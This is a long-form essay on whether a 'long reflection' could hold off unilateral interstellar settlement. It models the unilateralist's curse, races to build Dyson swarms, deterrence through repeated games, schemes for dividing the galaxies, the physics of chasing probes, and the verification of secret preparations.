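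All of this is only an illustration. Nobody knows what h would be, and the formula relies on several weak assumptions.

The calculation treats all actors as equally dangerous, but this is easy to fix. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts an actor as six if it is six times as dangerous as the others. So a government with a yearly chance of one in a thousand would count as a thousand ordinary actors, and adding it to the example would cut the chance of success from 37% to about 14%.

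The weakest assumption is that people decide independently. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and told colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other scientists had also kept quiet. A war could change all their minds in the same month. In a long reflection, centuries of calm might therefore be a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis. Fear of a breach could also cause one if well-meaning actors distrusted their rivals and moved first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption".

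Correlated errors can also make restraint last longer. In the single-decision model, at least one of twenty people takes an act with a value of −1 in 97% of cases, but in only about 65% if half the variance in their errors comes from a common source. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, they would behave more like one person with one chance of being wrong. But a vote would no longer catch the error, because they would all make it together. Uncertainty about h has a similar effect. If h is equally likely to be one in 100 million or two in a million for everyone, the average is still about one in a million, but the chance of success in the main example rises from 37% to 56%.

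The formula also assumes that actors make a fresh judgment every year. If they never reconsidered their first judgment, the length of the reflection would not matter. Suppose that each of the 1,000 actors gets a new leader every ten years, and that each leader makes one independent estimate with normally distributed errors. The chance of success over 1,000 years is 37% if the act is bad enough that only an error of at least 4.3 standard deviations could make it look good, and 99% if it would take an error of at least 5.2. So shrinking everyone's errors by less than a fifth would raise the chance of success from 37% to 99%. This would make better information extremely valuable, but it depends on extreme errors being as rare as a normal distribution implies, which is doubtful because actual leaders include fanatics and people who lose touch with reality.

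### Mistakes and differences in goals

Remedies for the curse, such as better information, only work on people who share everyone else's goals, according to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the idea to groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems. In its example, ten organisations each have a 10% chance of misjudging a proposal, so there is only a 35% chance that none of them goes ahead by mistake. If checking their own and one another's reasoning cuts the error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%. The essay adds that anyone who acts much earlier than the others has probably acted too early, which would give an altruist about to launch the first probe good reason to worry.

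A long reflection would be harder to protect this way because its participants disagree about values as well as facts. Two people could agree on everything a launch would cause and still disagree about whether it was good, if only one of them thinks that creating happy people is as important as helping existing people. If one of them is making a moral mistake that argument could correct, the model still roughly applies, and discussion may help. If they still disagree after hearing every argument, there may be no shared V* for them to estimate, and one person's refusal gives the other little reason to hesitate. Actors who want the stars for themselves have even less reason to hesitate when others refuse.

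Geoengineering is a simpler case. Economists call a country a "free driver" if it can cheaply cool the planet by itself and so sets the temperature for everyone. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses this idea to model a country whose people face lethal combinations of heat and humidity. The threat that it will act alone may be enough to make other countries start cooling the planet together first. Its government may have estimated the effects on everyone correctly and still decided to save its own people. In that case, other countries' data would not change its mind, and they would have to offer it another way to keep its people alive or stop it by force.

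## Why some groups would gain by not waiting

Some groups would deliberately break a long reflection. They might want a larger share of what lies beyond Earth, already feel certain about what is valuable, expect a rival to break it first, or hope to get away from everyone else. A concession that persuades one of these groups to wait can be worthless to another.

### Four reasons to go early

The wish for a larger share is the most familiar motive, and governments already express it about the solar system. On the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under its own law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). It called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in outer space (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls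 for space development on election night*). Settling the solar system would not breach a narrow ban. But a government that wants to be first in space is unlikely to lose that ambition at the edge of the solar system, and it could easily become an expansionist faction, meaning a group that wants to claim resources or spread its values as widely and quickly as it can.

A group that is certain about its values may see a reason not to wait even if it doesn't want any stars for its own use. If its members believe that scripture or a philosophical argument has already settled what the stars should be used for, then centuries of debate offer them only the risk that everyone else will choose something worse. In theory they should expect a fair debate to vindicate them, but many people who are sure they are right are much less sure that others will listen.

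A government that would prefer everyone to wait may still go ahead because it fears a rival will. Suppose it values a world where everyone waits at 10, going first at 8, an open race at 4 and being left behind at 0. If it thinks a rival will go with probability p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average and going is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. It does better by going whenever p is above one in three. Two such governments could therefore start a race that neither wanted, even if each thought the other would probably wait.

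A persecuted minority, rulers who expect a revolution, or citizens who fear the restraint regime itself might hope to escape. They would need only one star system out of everyone's reach, and a bigger share of the galaxy would have no value to them if the authority they were fleeing administered it.

### What a year of delay costs

The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, which is four galaxies a year if about twenty billion are within reach. A reflection of 1,000 years would shrink the reachable universe by one part in five million, and MacAskill's 10,000 years would shrink it by one part in 500,000.

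Anyone who cares about the total value of the future should think the delay well worthwhile. If a 1,000-year reflection raised the expected value of the future by only 0.001 per cent, the gain would be fifty times the loss. Bostrom reached a similar view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He counted the lives forgone by settling space late, but still concluded that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

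A group that cares about its own share of the stars can lose nearly all of it by waiting a year. Suppose two factions have equally fast probes and one launches a year before the other. Both set out from the same place, so the early faction reaches every star first. The faction that waited may lose every star it would have held, even though a year's delay loses humanity as a whole only four galaxies out of twenty billion.

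The value of arriving first depends on whether a group can hold what it reaches. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks newly arrived settlers would be vulnerable for perhaps twenty years, until they had built a basic energy supply around their star. After that, he expects a defender to need only about a fifth of the resources an attacker of the same size would use. If he is right, a group with a thirty-year lead could probably keep its territory, while a lead of only one year would probably start a fight.

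People who care about total value may still be impatient, because they may disagree about what is valuable. A group that thinks a galaxy full of other people's projects is worth almost nothing will count only the galaxies it controls. Even if its members were sincere altruists, they would act as if they were greedy for territory.

### A head start around the Sun

Stone expects the decisive race to happen long before anyone settles another star. He divides the competition into contests for the Earth, the solar system and the galaxy, and guesses that the first will determine about 70% of the long-term outcome, the second about 30% and the third almost nothing. Whoever dominated the solar system could block other people's interstellar missions, for instance by interfering with the lasers that pushed their spacecraft.

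The contest for the solar system would centre on a Dyson swarm, a large array of solar collectors around the Sun. A company would mine an asteroid, make collectors from the material and use their power to mine more. Progress would seem slow for decades. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published a plan in 2013 for dismantling Mercury over thirty-one years, in which 99% of the material arrives in the last four.

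By Stone's calculation, the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of this feedback. A rival who started then would need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. After five years the multiple would be about 150, or $75 billion. A rich government could afford either sum, but it might not be able to manufacture and launch that many collectors in time. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

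If a swarm grows by a factor g each year, a rival who starts L years late needs g^L times the investment to catch up. Stone's figure for four years implies almost threefold growth a year. A gap can also widen on Earth, though more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. If they began equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years.

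Stone's claim that a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth looks wrong. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and people use roughly 2 × 10^13 watts.

| Share of the Sun's output captured | Power in watts | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
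| All of it | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.2 billion times | 19 trillion times |
| A thousandth | 3.8 × 10^23 | 2.2 million times | 19 billion times |

A complete swarm that converted a third of the Sun's light into electricity would produce about 700 million times the sunlight reaching Earth. Neither comparison gives that figure for a thousandth of a swarm, so Stone may have mistakenly used the figure for a whole one. The mistake doesn't hurt the argument much, since even the lower multiple would be overwhelming. Collectors with the same efficiency, covering an area about the size of Denmark and orbiting at Earth's distance from the Sun, would produce as much energy as people use today.

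One reader of Stone's argument asked why he was confident that a full swarm would take between twenty and sixty years. Stone conceded that the range was a subjective judgment, based mostly on his own unfinished reworking of the 2013 plan. The reader pointed out that an industry starting at a billion kilograms and doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Faster growth would put late starters at a greater disadvantage. With monthly doubling, a rival who started six months late would need 64 times the investment, nearly as much as Stone's rival needs after four years.

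The same reader doubted that anyone would get such a head start, because factories that could copy themselves in space could presumably also do so on Earth. Every power that had them would start growing at once, knowing that a year's delay could be fatal. Stone replied that a country trailing on Earth might still overtake the leader by putting its resources into space while the others were busy competing on Earth. Another commenter suspected that growth on Earth alone would give somebody a decisive lead first, so the swarm would add little.

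A more sceptical reader likened the gap between today's space-mining research and a full self-replicating industry to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing it quickly would take a programme bigger than Apollo, which nobody could run in secret. This is a good objection to a secret swarm built with the industry of the 2020s, but it is much weaker if AI has already automated engineering, which is the case Stone has in mind.

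The narrow ban does not affect this contest, since a Dyson swarm is not an interstellar probe and its owner could always take it down. Stone points out that every step in building one, from mining asteroids to collecting sunlight, already has legal precedent. If a restraint regime policed only starships, one company could still acquire the power to decide who launched them. The regime would probably also have to limit how much of the Sun's energy any one group could control, and to set that limit early, as with asteroid mining. In the Forethought essay that proposed conditions on travel beyond the solar system, MacAskill suggests that limits on space resources could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But if the space economy tripled every year, it would grow from 1% to more than the size of Earth's economy in a little over four years, assuming Earth's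 economy did not grow.

### What a race does to the racers

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models where unrestrained settlement of space might lead. Hanson assumed that nobody can travel faster than light and that no authority controls the frontier. Settlers at each stop decide how long to stay, how many new craft to launch and how fast to send them. Those who put more of their resources into launching tend to reach the next stars first, and the settlers there inherit their habits. After enough rounds, the settlers at the frontier are descendants of the fastest spreaders, whatever the first settlers wanted. The stars are a commons because nobody owns them in advance, so each wave has a reason to use up resources racing for them.

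A group that expands faster than another could soon hold almost all the settlements. Suppose two groups begin with one settlement each. In every round, each settlement of the first group is replaced by two new ones and each settlement of the second by three, perhaps because the first group uses some of its resources for art or for making its people happy. After ten rounds the first group has 1,024 of about 60,000 settlements, or less than 2%. After twenty it has 0.03%.

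Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, has argued that kinder settlers need not lose to the fastest spreaders. They could copy them while the frontier was moving and turn to what they valued afterwards, because the resources they gave up along the way would be small compared with what they held at the end. This seems right for groups that have firm goals and set out at the same time. It doesn't help a group that is still deliberating when the others leave, or settlers who forget their original purpose after a thousand generations of behaving as if only speed mattered, though AI systems might preserve that purpose for them.

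Hanson's argument implies that a long reflection would be harder to end well. If people agreed on a cautious plan for the galaxy but left the frontier ungoverned, settlers who ignored the plan would gradually replace those who followed it.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Rivals often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. MacAskill applies this idea to slowing down AI. He worries that either the United States or China might break a commitment and try to leap ahead before the other found out. But he expects each to find out fairly soon, making this a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is much easier to sustain.

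The delay before discovery decides how well this works. Let R be what each side gets per period while both cooperate, T the higher payoff to a side that cheats while the other still cooperates, and P what both get once cooperation has collapsed. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, says how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with one today. If the cheating is discovered after k periods, the cheater gets T for k periods and P ever after. Averaged over time with the same discounting, that is worth T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, while honest cooperation is worth R. Cooperation therefore holds if:

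d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If d = 0.9, then d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so cooperation survives a delay of up to six periods in discovering cheating. For a more patient government with d = 0.99, the limit rises to 68 periods. A leader who might lose office next year has a lower d, so cooperation survives only if cheating is discovered sooner.

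All this assumes that the other side can take away the cheater's advantage. A group that had already launched probes, or was far ahead in building a swarm, might keep most of its gains after discovery. Let W replace P as the cheater's payoff per period from then on.

| Cheater's payoff after discovery (W) | Longest delay that cooperation survives, with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 (full punishment) | 6 periods |
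| 2 | 3 periods |
| 2.5 | 2 periods |
| 3 or more | None |

Once W is at least as high as R, the cheater does better than an honest partner before discovery and no worse afterwards, so cooperation fails for every value of d below 1. If W is higher than T, because the prize is a galaxy, the governments that care most about the distant future have the most to gain by cheating, although they are normally reliable partners in a repeated game. The long-term thinking that defenders of a long reflection want to encourage would then increase the temptation to break it.

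Retaliation could still deter a breach in its early stages, while inspectors can seal a factory or other countries can cut off its supplies. Deterrence therefore depends on how long discovery takes compared with how long the group needs to get beyond anyone's reach. If a swarm takes four years to become uncatchable and rivals need five to recognise it, the threat of punishment will not deter the group.

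### Promising everyone a share

Rivals can also make cheating less tempting by raising what honest participants expect to get. Suppose a faction's agreed share of the reachable stars is s, and a breach would win it everything with probability q and leave it with nothing otherwise. If it values each extra star as much as the last, it will keep the agreement only while it thinks q is below s. With twenty equal shares, that means below 5%. A faction that values each extra star less than the last will keep the agreement at higher values of q, up to about 22% if, for example, it values a share at its square root.

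MacAskill applies this argument to the race to build superintelligence. He says that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing, so the United States should be willing to share the benefits with China in return for a safer path. Both options give the same amount on average, so his conclusion depends on the last fifth of the pie being worth less than an average fifth. This is surely true of personal consumption, since nobody needs a second galaxy to live comfortably. It is much less obvious for a utilitarian who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds, or for a ruler who wants no rivals.

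Confidence also makes bargains harder. If one power thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race and the other thinks it has a 40% chance, together they want 120% of the pie. But if both expect the race to destroy a quarter of the pie, they would settle for 60% and 30%, which leaves 10% to bargain over.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that competition turns people into whatever wins and fills their heads with whichever ideas spread best, before they have worked out what they want. He hopes that AI systems acting faithfully for their users could do the competing, protecting and increasing each person's resources while that person thinks. Nobody would then lose influence by being slow to decide, which could reassure groups that are mainly afraid of falling behind. But this wouldn't keep the stars unclaimed without an agreement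 that makes launching early pointless, because an AI competing well for a thoughtful owner would otherwise have as much reason as any other to launch a probe early.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Its supplement on space governance sketches an agreement under which everyone alive would receive a claim on space, which they could keep or sell. Dividing twenty billion galaxies equally among eight billion people would give each person about two and a half. Settlers could not practise slavery or torture. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, the supplement suggests that every probe might carry an enforcing AI to stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project left galaxy auctions out of the main text because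 it worried about how policymakers in Washington would react.

A scheme like this addresses some motives much better than others. It does most for people who fear being left behind, as long as they trust it. It offers a zealot two and a half galaxies to run by the principles they think are right, which may not be much comfort while everyone else runs billions of galaxies by principles the zealot thinks are wrong. It does little for people who want to escape, because their ship would have an enforcing AI on board.

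Dividing the galaxies in advance also answers one of the questions that the long reflection is meant to consider. If people concluded after 500 years that most stars should stay untouched, billions of owners would have a reason to disagree. MacAskill thinks nobody is yet wise enough to say how space resources should be used, and he favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements that helped to bring in countries besides the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years. However, a share in the galaxies that might expire gives a nervous government less reason to hold back. A compromise might guarantee each party a fixed portion of whatever settlement people eventually allow, or a fixed share of the votes on it, without assigning any stars.

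### Who would own the galaxies

The most pointed criticism of the supplement is that it would make today's inequality permanent. Since people could exchange their claims for money or other assets on Earth, whoever was rich when AGI arrived could buy galaxies from people who were not. Critics compare this with Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply, so a few owners soon controlled much of the economy. They add that owning more galaxies could bring longer life as well as luxury. If energy limits how long a mind can run, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

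The inequality would also affect restraint before anyone left Earth. If people expected wealth to turn into permanent ownership of the stars, they would grab as much wealth as they could beforehand and resist any safety measure that slowed them down. The supplement warns of a similar problem, that a division based on bargaining power would encourage people to compete for position during the intelligence explosion, when they ought to be cooperating to reduce risk.

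One proposed fix is to forbid sales, as many countries do with organs, but this would block some trades that both sides wanted. Another is to allocate the stars in stages, for instance those within 1,000 light years now and each further shell later, so that people could correct an unfair first round. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, and releasing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Staging would suit a long reflection because it leaves most of the decision open. But people could copy themselves to enlarge their later shares, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person.

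Some people doubt that the poor would sell. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, argued that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if most owners cared only mildly about their galaxies. One informal estimate partly supports this. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as all the assets on Earth, each would cost about $25,000, while average wealth is about $60,000 per person. The same estimate suggests that if the price fell below 1% of that, later rulers would probably call the sales unfair and reverse them, or shoot down the owners' probes.

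The commenter was also unhappy about giving large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. Others answered that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a few hundred years. That last prediction may no longer hold. Another participant pointed out that a believer could tell a capable AI assistant to keep them faithful, and that the practice might spread as people competed to show their loyalty. One proposed rule would ban permanent commitments made without some awareness of what they ruled out, but someone would have to enforce it inside people's homes and minds.

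A guaranteed share also depends on someone being able to honour it later. *On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the idea that today's property rights will survive superintelligence as a failure of imagination. Defenders of the idea reply that AI systems trained to obey the law and serve their users could carry the existing economy into the new era, partly because the people in charge would be rich and have little time to invent anything else. A faction deciding whether to wait would have to judge which side is right. If it expects whoever controls the most powerful AI to ignore old promises, the guarantee of a tenth of the galaxy does not weaken its reason to go first.

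## What could be done after an unauthorised launch to other stars

Once a group has launched a self-replicating probe, others can stop it only by overtaking it, reaching its destination first or defeating whatever it builds there. They would need to know where it was going and would usually need faster craft. This might work against a slow probe, but almost certainly not against a fast one bound for a nearby star.

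### Running away

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, asked what would happen in deep space if police pursued criminals or a powerful group tried to restrain a weaker one. They assumed that people could expand their factories to use any new resources they reached, and could copy natural processes, including some mental ones. On those assumptions, the most likely choices are to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. They concluded that either would be fairly easy for any reasonably large spacefaring group. Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, which contains the chapter, wrote that a group that leaves early enough can therefore never be caught, and that rulers who realise this may start colonising first.

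*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes two ways a group could escape. It could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that by the time the authorities worked out its direction, no pursuer could catch it. This would be easier once people lived around several stars, since news of the departure might take years to arrive. Or the group could send probes in all directions and count on the authorities missing at least one.

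### What a launch would cost

The same paper estimates how much energy it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that people had already built a Dyson swarm out of Mercury, that the swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power, and that a fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, transferred half of that power to the probes. The probes would then need rockets only for braking. Each would carry a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Nobody knows how to build one, but the smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that produces more acorns.

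| How the probe brakes | Launch speed (c = speed of light) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

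These times allow for spare probes. At 0.99c a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so the plan sends forty to each galaxy, compared with two at the lower speeds. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant targets.

The results depend heavily on the replicator's mass being 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, like one the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980, the launches would use 750 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

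A breakaway group would need only one probe and one star. A 15-tonne probe moving at 0.8c carries as much energy as the world now uses in about seventeen months, so its launch would be hard to hide. Slow probes need far less energy. The paper's rocket figures imply that a probe with a total launch mass of about 100 grams could bring a replicator to a stop from 0.1c. Allowing for losses in the launcher, a one-gigawatt power station could supply the launch energy in about a day, and the probe would reach the nearest star in 42 years. Energy controls would therefore do little to stop slow probes, so a regime would have to control the replicators themselves.

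### The chase

Suppose a probe leaves at 0.8c and the authorities send a faster craft after it ten years later, at 0.9c. The probe is by then 8 light years away. The gap closes by a tenth of a light year each year, so the chaser catches up after 80 more years, 72 light years from home. In general, if the head start is h years and the two speeds are v₁ and v₂, as fractions of the speed of light, the distance from home is:

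D = h·v₁·v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

A chaser can catch a probe only by travelling faster, and the closer the probe's speed is to that of light, the less the chaser can exceed it. A chaser at 0.999c would need 1,100 years to catch a probe that had left ten years earlier at 0.99c.

The probe in the first example could easily stop before it had gone 72 light years. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, which implies about 6,000 systems within that range. The paper also shows that a faster craft with speed v₂ can reach a star L light years away before a craft with speed v₁ if it launches less than L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) years later. The table applies this condition to three destinations.

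| Probe's speed | Chaser's speed | Nearest star (4.2 light years) | Star 40 light years away | Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 2 weeks | 4 months | 23,000 years |
| 0.8c | 0.9c | 7 months | 5.6 years | 350,000 years |
| 0.8c | 0.99c | 1 year | 9.6 years | 600,000 years |
| 0.1c | 0.2c | 21 years | 200 years | 12.5 million years |

Distant places are easier to defend than nearby stars. Sandberg concludes that when two groups start together, the one with more resources wins unless it is surprised, because it can send faster probes to the same places. A small group of runaways would normally lose a race to Andromeda against the rest of humanity, but it could stop at nearby stars to gather resources. In one of the paper's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83c, which take 240 years to reach a place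 200 light years away. Its rival can manage only 0.55c at first, but it spends some years collecting energy from nearby systems before a final dash and arrives after 214 years. This assumes that the rival can use what it collects almost immediately, whereas the 2013 paper implies a wait of about forty years.

A chaser that only has to hit the probe needs no braking fuel, so it can be much lighter than its target. In the first example the two meet at about 0.36c, and each gram of the chaser would strike with the energy of 1.5 kilotons of TNT, whereas the probes in the 2013 paper are built to survive a grenade. The probe would be hard to find, since a coasting probe could be cold, dark and about a square centimetre across. If the authorities misjudged its direction by one part in a million, after 72 light years it would be more than four times the Earth–Sun distance from where they expected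 it. The chaser's own sensors could correct some of this error as it came closer. A laser beam would reach the same probe sooner, 40 light years out, but nobody could adjust its aim on the way.

### Getting there first

The authorities could avoid the chase by occupying the destinations before anyone escaped. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is the best way to prevent escape, and that it would mean putting "police probes" in most of the universe. These probes could leave the galaxies unused and act only to stop unauthorised changes. On the paper's figures, sending them would take a few hours of the Sun's energy output.

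Sending probes to guard other stars would be self-defeating during a long reflection, because the authorities would have to break their own ban on launches. Guards that touched nothing could keep every choice open at nearby stars, where new orders would arrive within decades. But orders to a galaxy a billion light years away would take more than a billion years, and the expansion of the universe would put some guards beyond the reach of any message. The authorities would have to decide permanently what to forbid in such distant places before the reflection had reached any conclusions, and trust the probes never to deviate from their instructions. Rival governments also could not tell a police probe from a settler's probe until it was too late, so launching one could easily set off the race to settle space that it was meant to prevent.

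Trying to prevent escape might also do more harm than the escape itself. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that escaped probes would probably not transform much of the universe, but that trying to stop them might. If the runaways only wanted to be left alone around one star, the rest of humanity would lose very little by letting them go. However, no one could be sure that their descendants would stay there. Jordan Stone also worries, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), that some technologies could destroy a whole galaxy. Every independent star system adds an actor that might eventually use them, so without very strong governance a disaster becomes almost inevitable.

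### Whether the travellers might turn back

In a short post on the EA Forum, Andrew Kao suggested that settlers could hold the long reflection during the journey. They might spend thousands or millions of years travelling, and if they decided that settling space was wrong, they could turn around or, at worst, destroy themselves.

The idea works best for very long journeys. If people at home reflected for 1,000 years and then radioed their conclusion to a ship travelling at 0.8c, the message would reach it 4,000 light years out. A ship bound for Andromeda would still have almost two million years, by its own clocks, to consider it. But a ship bound for a star 72 light years away would arrive 910 years before the people at home finished reflecting.

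Turning around would also take a great deal of fuel. On the 2013 paper's figures, a fusion-powered probe travelling at 0.5c needs a launch mass of about 20 kilograms to bring its 30 grams to a stop. To stop, fly home at the same speed and stop again, it would need about 9,000 tonnes. Self-destruction would take almost no resources, but the travellers would have to choose it, and people who broke a worldwide agreement in order to leave are among the least likely to do so. Kao's proposal might make an authorised expedition to a distant galaxy reversible, provided that the ship would obey a recall, but it offers little protection against a breach.

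### Law without reach

In principle, governments would keep legal power over people who left without permission. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines how far the 1967 Outer Space Treaty would apply to missions to other stars. The treaty has 110 parties, including every country able to reach space. It forbids governments to claim territory in space, but each government keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it launches, and must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do there. Governments can also visit one another's installations, if access is reciprocal and they give reasonable notice.

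Most of these powers weaken with distance. An inspector cannot visit a probe between the stars, and an answer from a settlement 40 light years away would arrive 80 years after the question was sent. Haqq-Misra therefore expects that crews would have to make some decisions themselves. On a strict reading of the treaty, interstellar craft could not carry weapons, so an armed craft sent in pursuit might itself be illegal. A government could also withdraw from the treaty or ignore it.

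New law may not fill the gap. Haqq-Misra argues from the history of the Moon Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention that major spacefaring countries will resist any new body with authority over them, and that new space treaties will attract too few of these countries to be effective. This is a working hypothesis, and future politics could prove it wrong. Haqq-Misra also says any model of interstellar government should show that people could build the necessary infrastructure, establish that government from today's politics, and sustain it for generations.

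The threat of punishment might still deter people from sending a probe. A craft weighing a few kilograms cannot carry them, so the police could still arrest them, and their government could face sanctions. But this would not stop someone willing to go to prison in order to settle a galaxy. The senders might also escape if they could travel as data. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could in principle store the brain connections of everyone in Britain.

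### Fighting over a distant star

Authorities who arrived after the settlers would have to dislodge them. Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, compares attack and defence in a war between two galaxies whose inhabitants have reached the limits of technology. Lasers would arrive without warning, but they would be aimed at where things had been millions of years earlier. Missiles travelling close to the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but a defender would only need to nudge them off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, and their exhaust would make them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

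If this is right, a breach becomes permanent once the settlers are established. But the argument doesn't apply to young civilisations clustered around a few stars, as new settlers would be. Distance also protects them much less than it protects a rival galaxy. If an attacker 40 light years away fired a laser at them, its targeting information would be 80 years out of date when the laser arrived, compared with five million years for the rival galaxy.

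In the main example, even a chaser no faster than the probe would arrive only ten years after it. If Stone is right in guessing that settlers would be vulnerable for about twenty years, the authorities would have time to destroy a settlement. But they would have to send the weapons without knowing what they would find, and the settlers would need much less than twenty years to send a copy of their replicator onwards. A single power station could launch a copy at 0.1c, and the authorities would then have to start the chase again from further away.

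Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably invade, because defenders could burn up their resources and leave the invader with a loss. That threat would deter a rival who wanted the star, but not authorities who only wanted to stop anyone from using it. Those authorities would, however, be helping to destroy resources that the reflection was supposed to preserve.

### How early enforcement would have to come

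A probe launched from Earth's orbit at 0.8c would pass the orbit of Neptune in about five hours. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, warns that giant lasers could deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth, but not across the greater distances beyond. Attack may well have the advantage within the inner solar system, and Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that it already does in military space. Somebody with a large laser ready could therefore destroy a probe just after launch, if they were willing to fire within hours at a craft whose purpose they might not know. Such a laser would frighten every other government. So would a fleet of interceptors faster than any probe, since an interceptor carrying a replicator could itself be used to settle other stars.

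A restraint regime would therefore have to stop fast probes while someone was still building the launcher, its power supply or the replicator. If a probe left for the nearest star at 0.8c, a chaser travelling at 0.9c would have to leave within seven months to catch it before it arrived. In that time, the regime would have to notice the launch, agree on a response and send a craft that already existed.

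Interstellar travel may turn out to be slower or harder than this. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assumed, travel beyond the local group of galaxies would become difficult. They also say there may be an unknown limit on automation, on accelerating large objects or on how long machines can keep working. Breakthrough Starshot is a concept for pushing tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri with a laser, but the probes would only fly past and could not settle anything.

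Slower travel would make a breach much easier to correct. If a probe travelled at 0.1c and a chaser at 0.2c, the authorities could wait 21 years and still reach the nearest star first. They could build the interceptor after the launch instead of keeping one on alert. But more groups would be able to launch slow probes. If no machine could survive the journey and copy itself at the end, the regime could leave probes off its list of prohibited acts and concentrate on acts such as building a superintelligence that nobody could correct.

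Nobody can know how long either limit will hold, because engineers would keep working during the reflection. A regime that had relied on slow travel for a century would have to notice as soon as someone could reach 0.8c, because its 21 years would then shrink to months.

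## Detecting secret preparations, and the surveillance that would take

Since nobody could count on catching a fast probe, a restraint regime would have to detect a breach while it was still being prepared. Arms-control negotiators use the term "verification" for checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Satellites could spot some preparations, but others would fit inside a rented laboratory.

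### What each breach would show beforehand

| Breach | What outsiders could see | What only an inspector or informant could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast probe, at 0.8c | A huge launcher and the solar collectors to power it | Whether the cargo can copy itself |
| Slow probe, at 0.1c | A launcher using a large power station's output for about a day | The launcher's purpose, and the cargo |
| Superintelligence that nobody can correct | Power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat at large computing sites | What the chips are doing, and where any small sites are |
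| Permanent rule by one group | Perhaps mass orders of robot soldiers or police | Whose commands the robots obey |
| Signal to extraterrestrials | A powerful transmitter | Where it will point and what it will send |

Waste heat is the hardest of these signs to suppress, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. According to Stanford HAI, an AI institute, imagery analysts and student researchers used thermal satellite images to work out that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. Large computing sites also give off a lot of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts. That would supply roughly 100,000 American homes.

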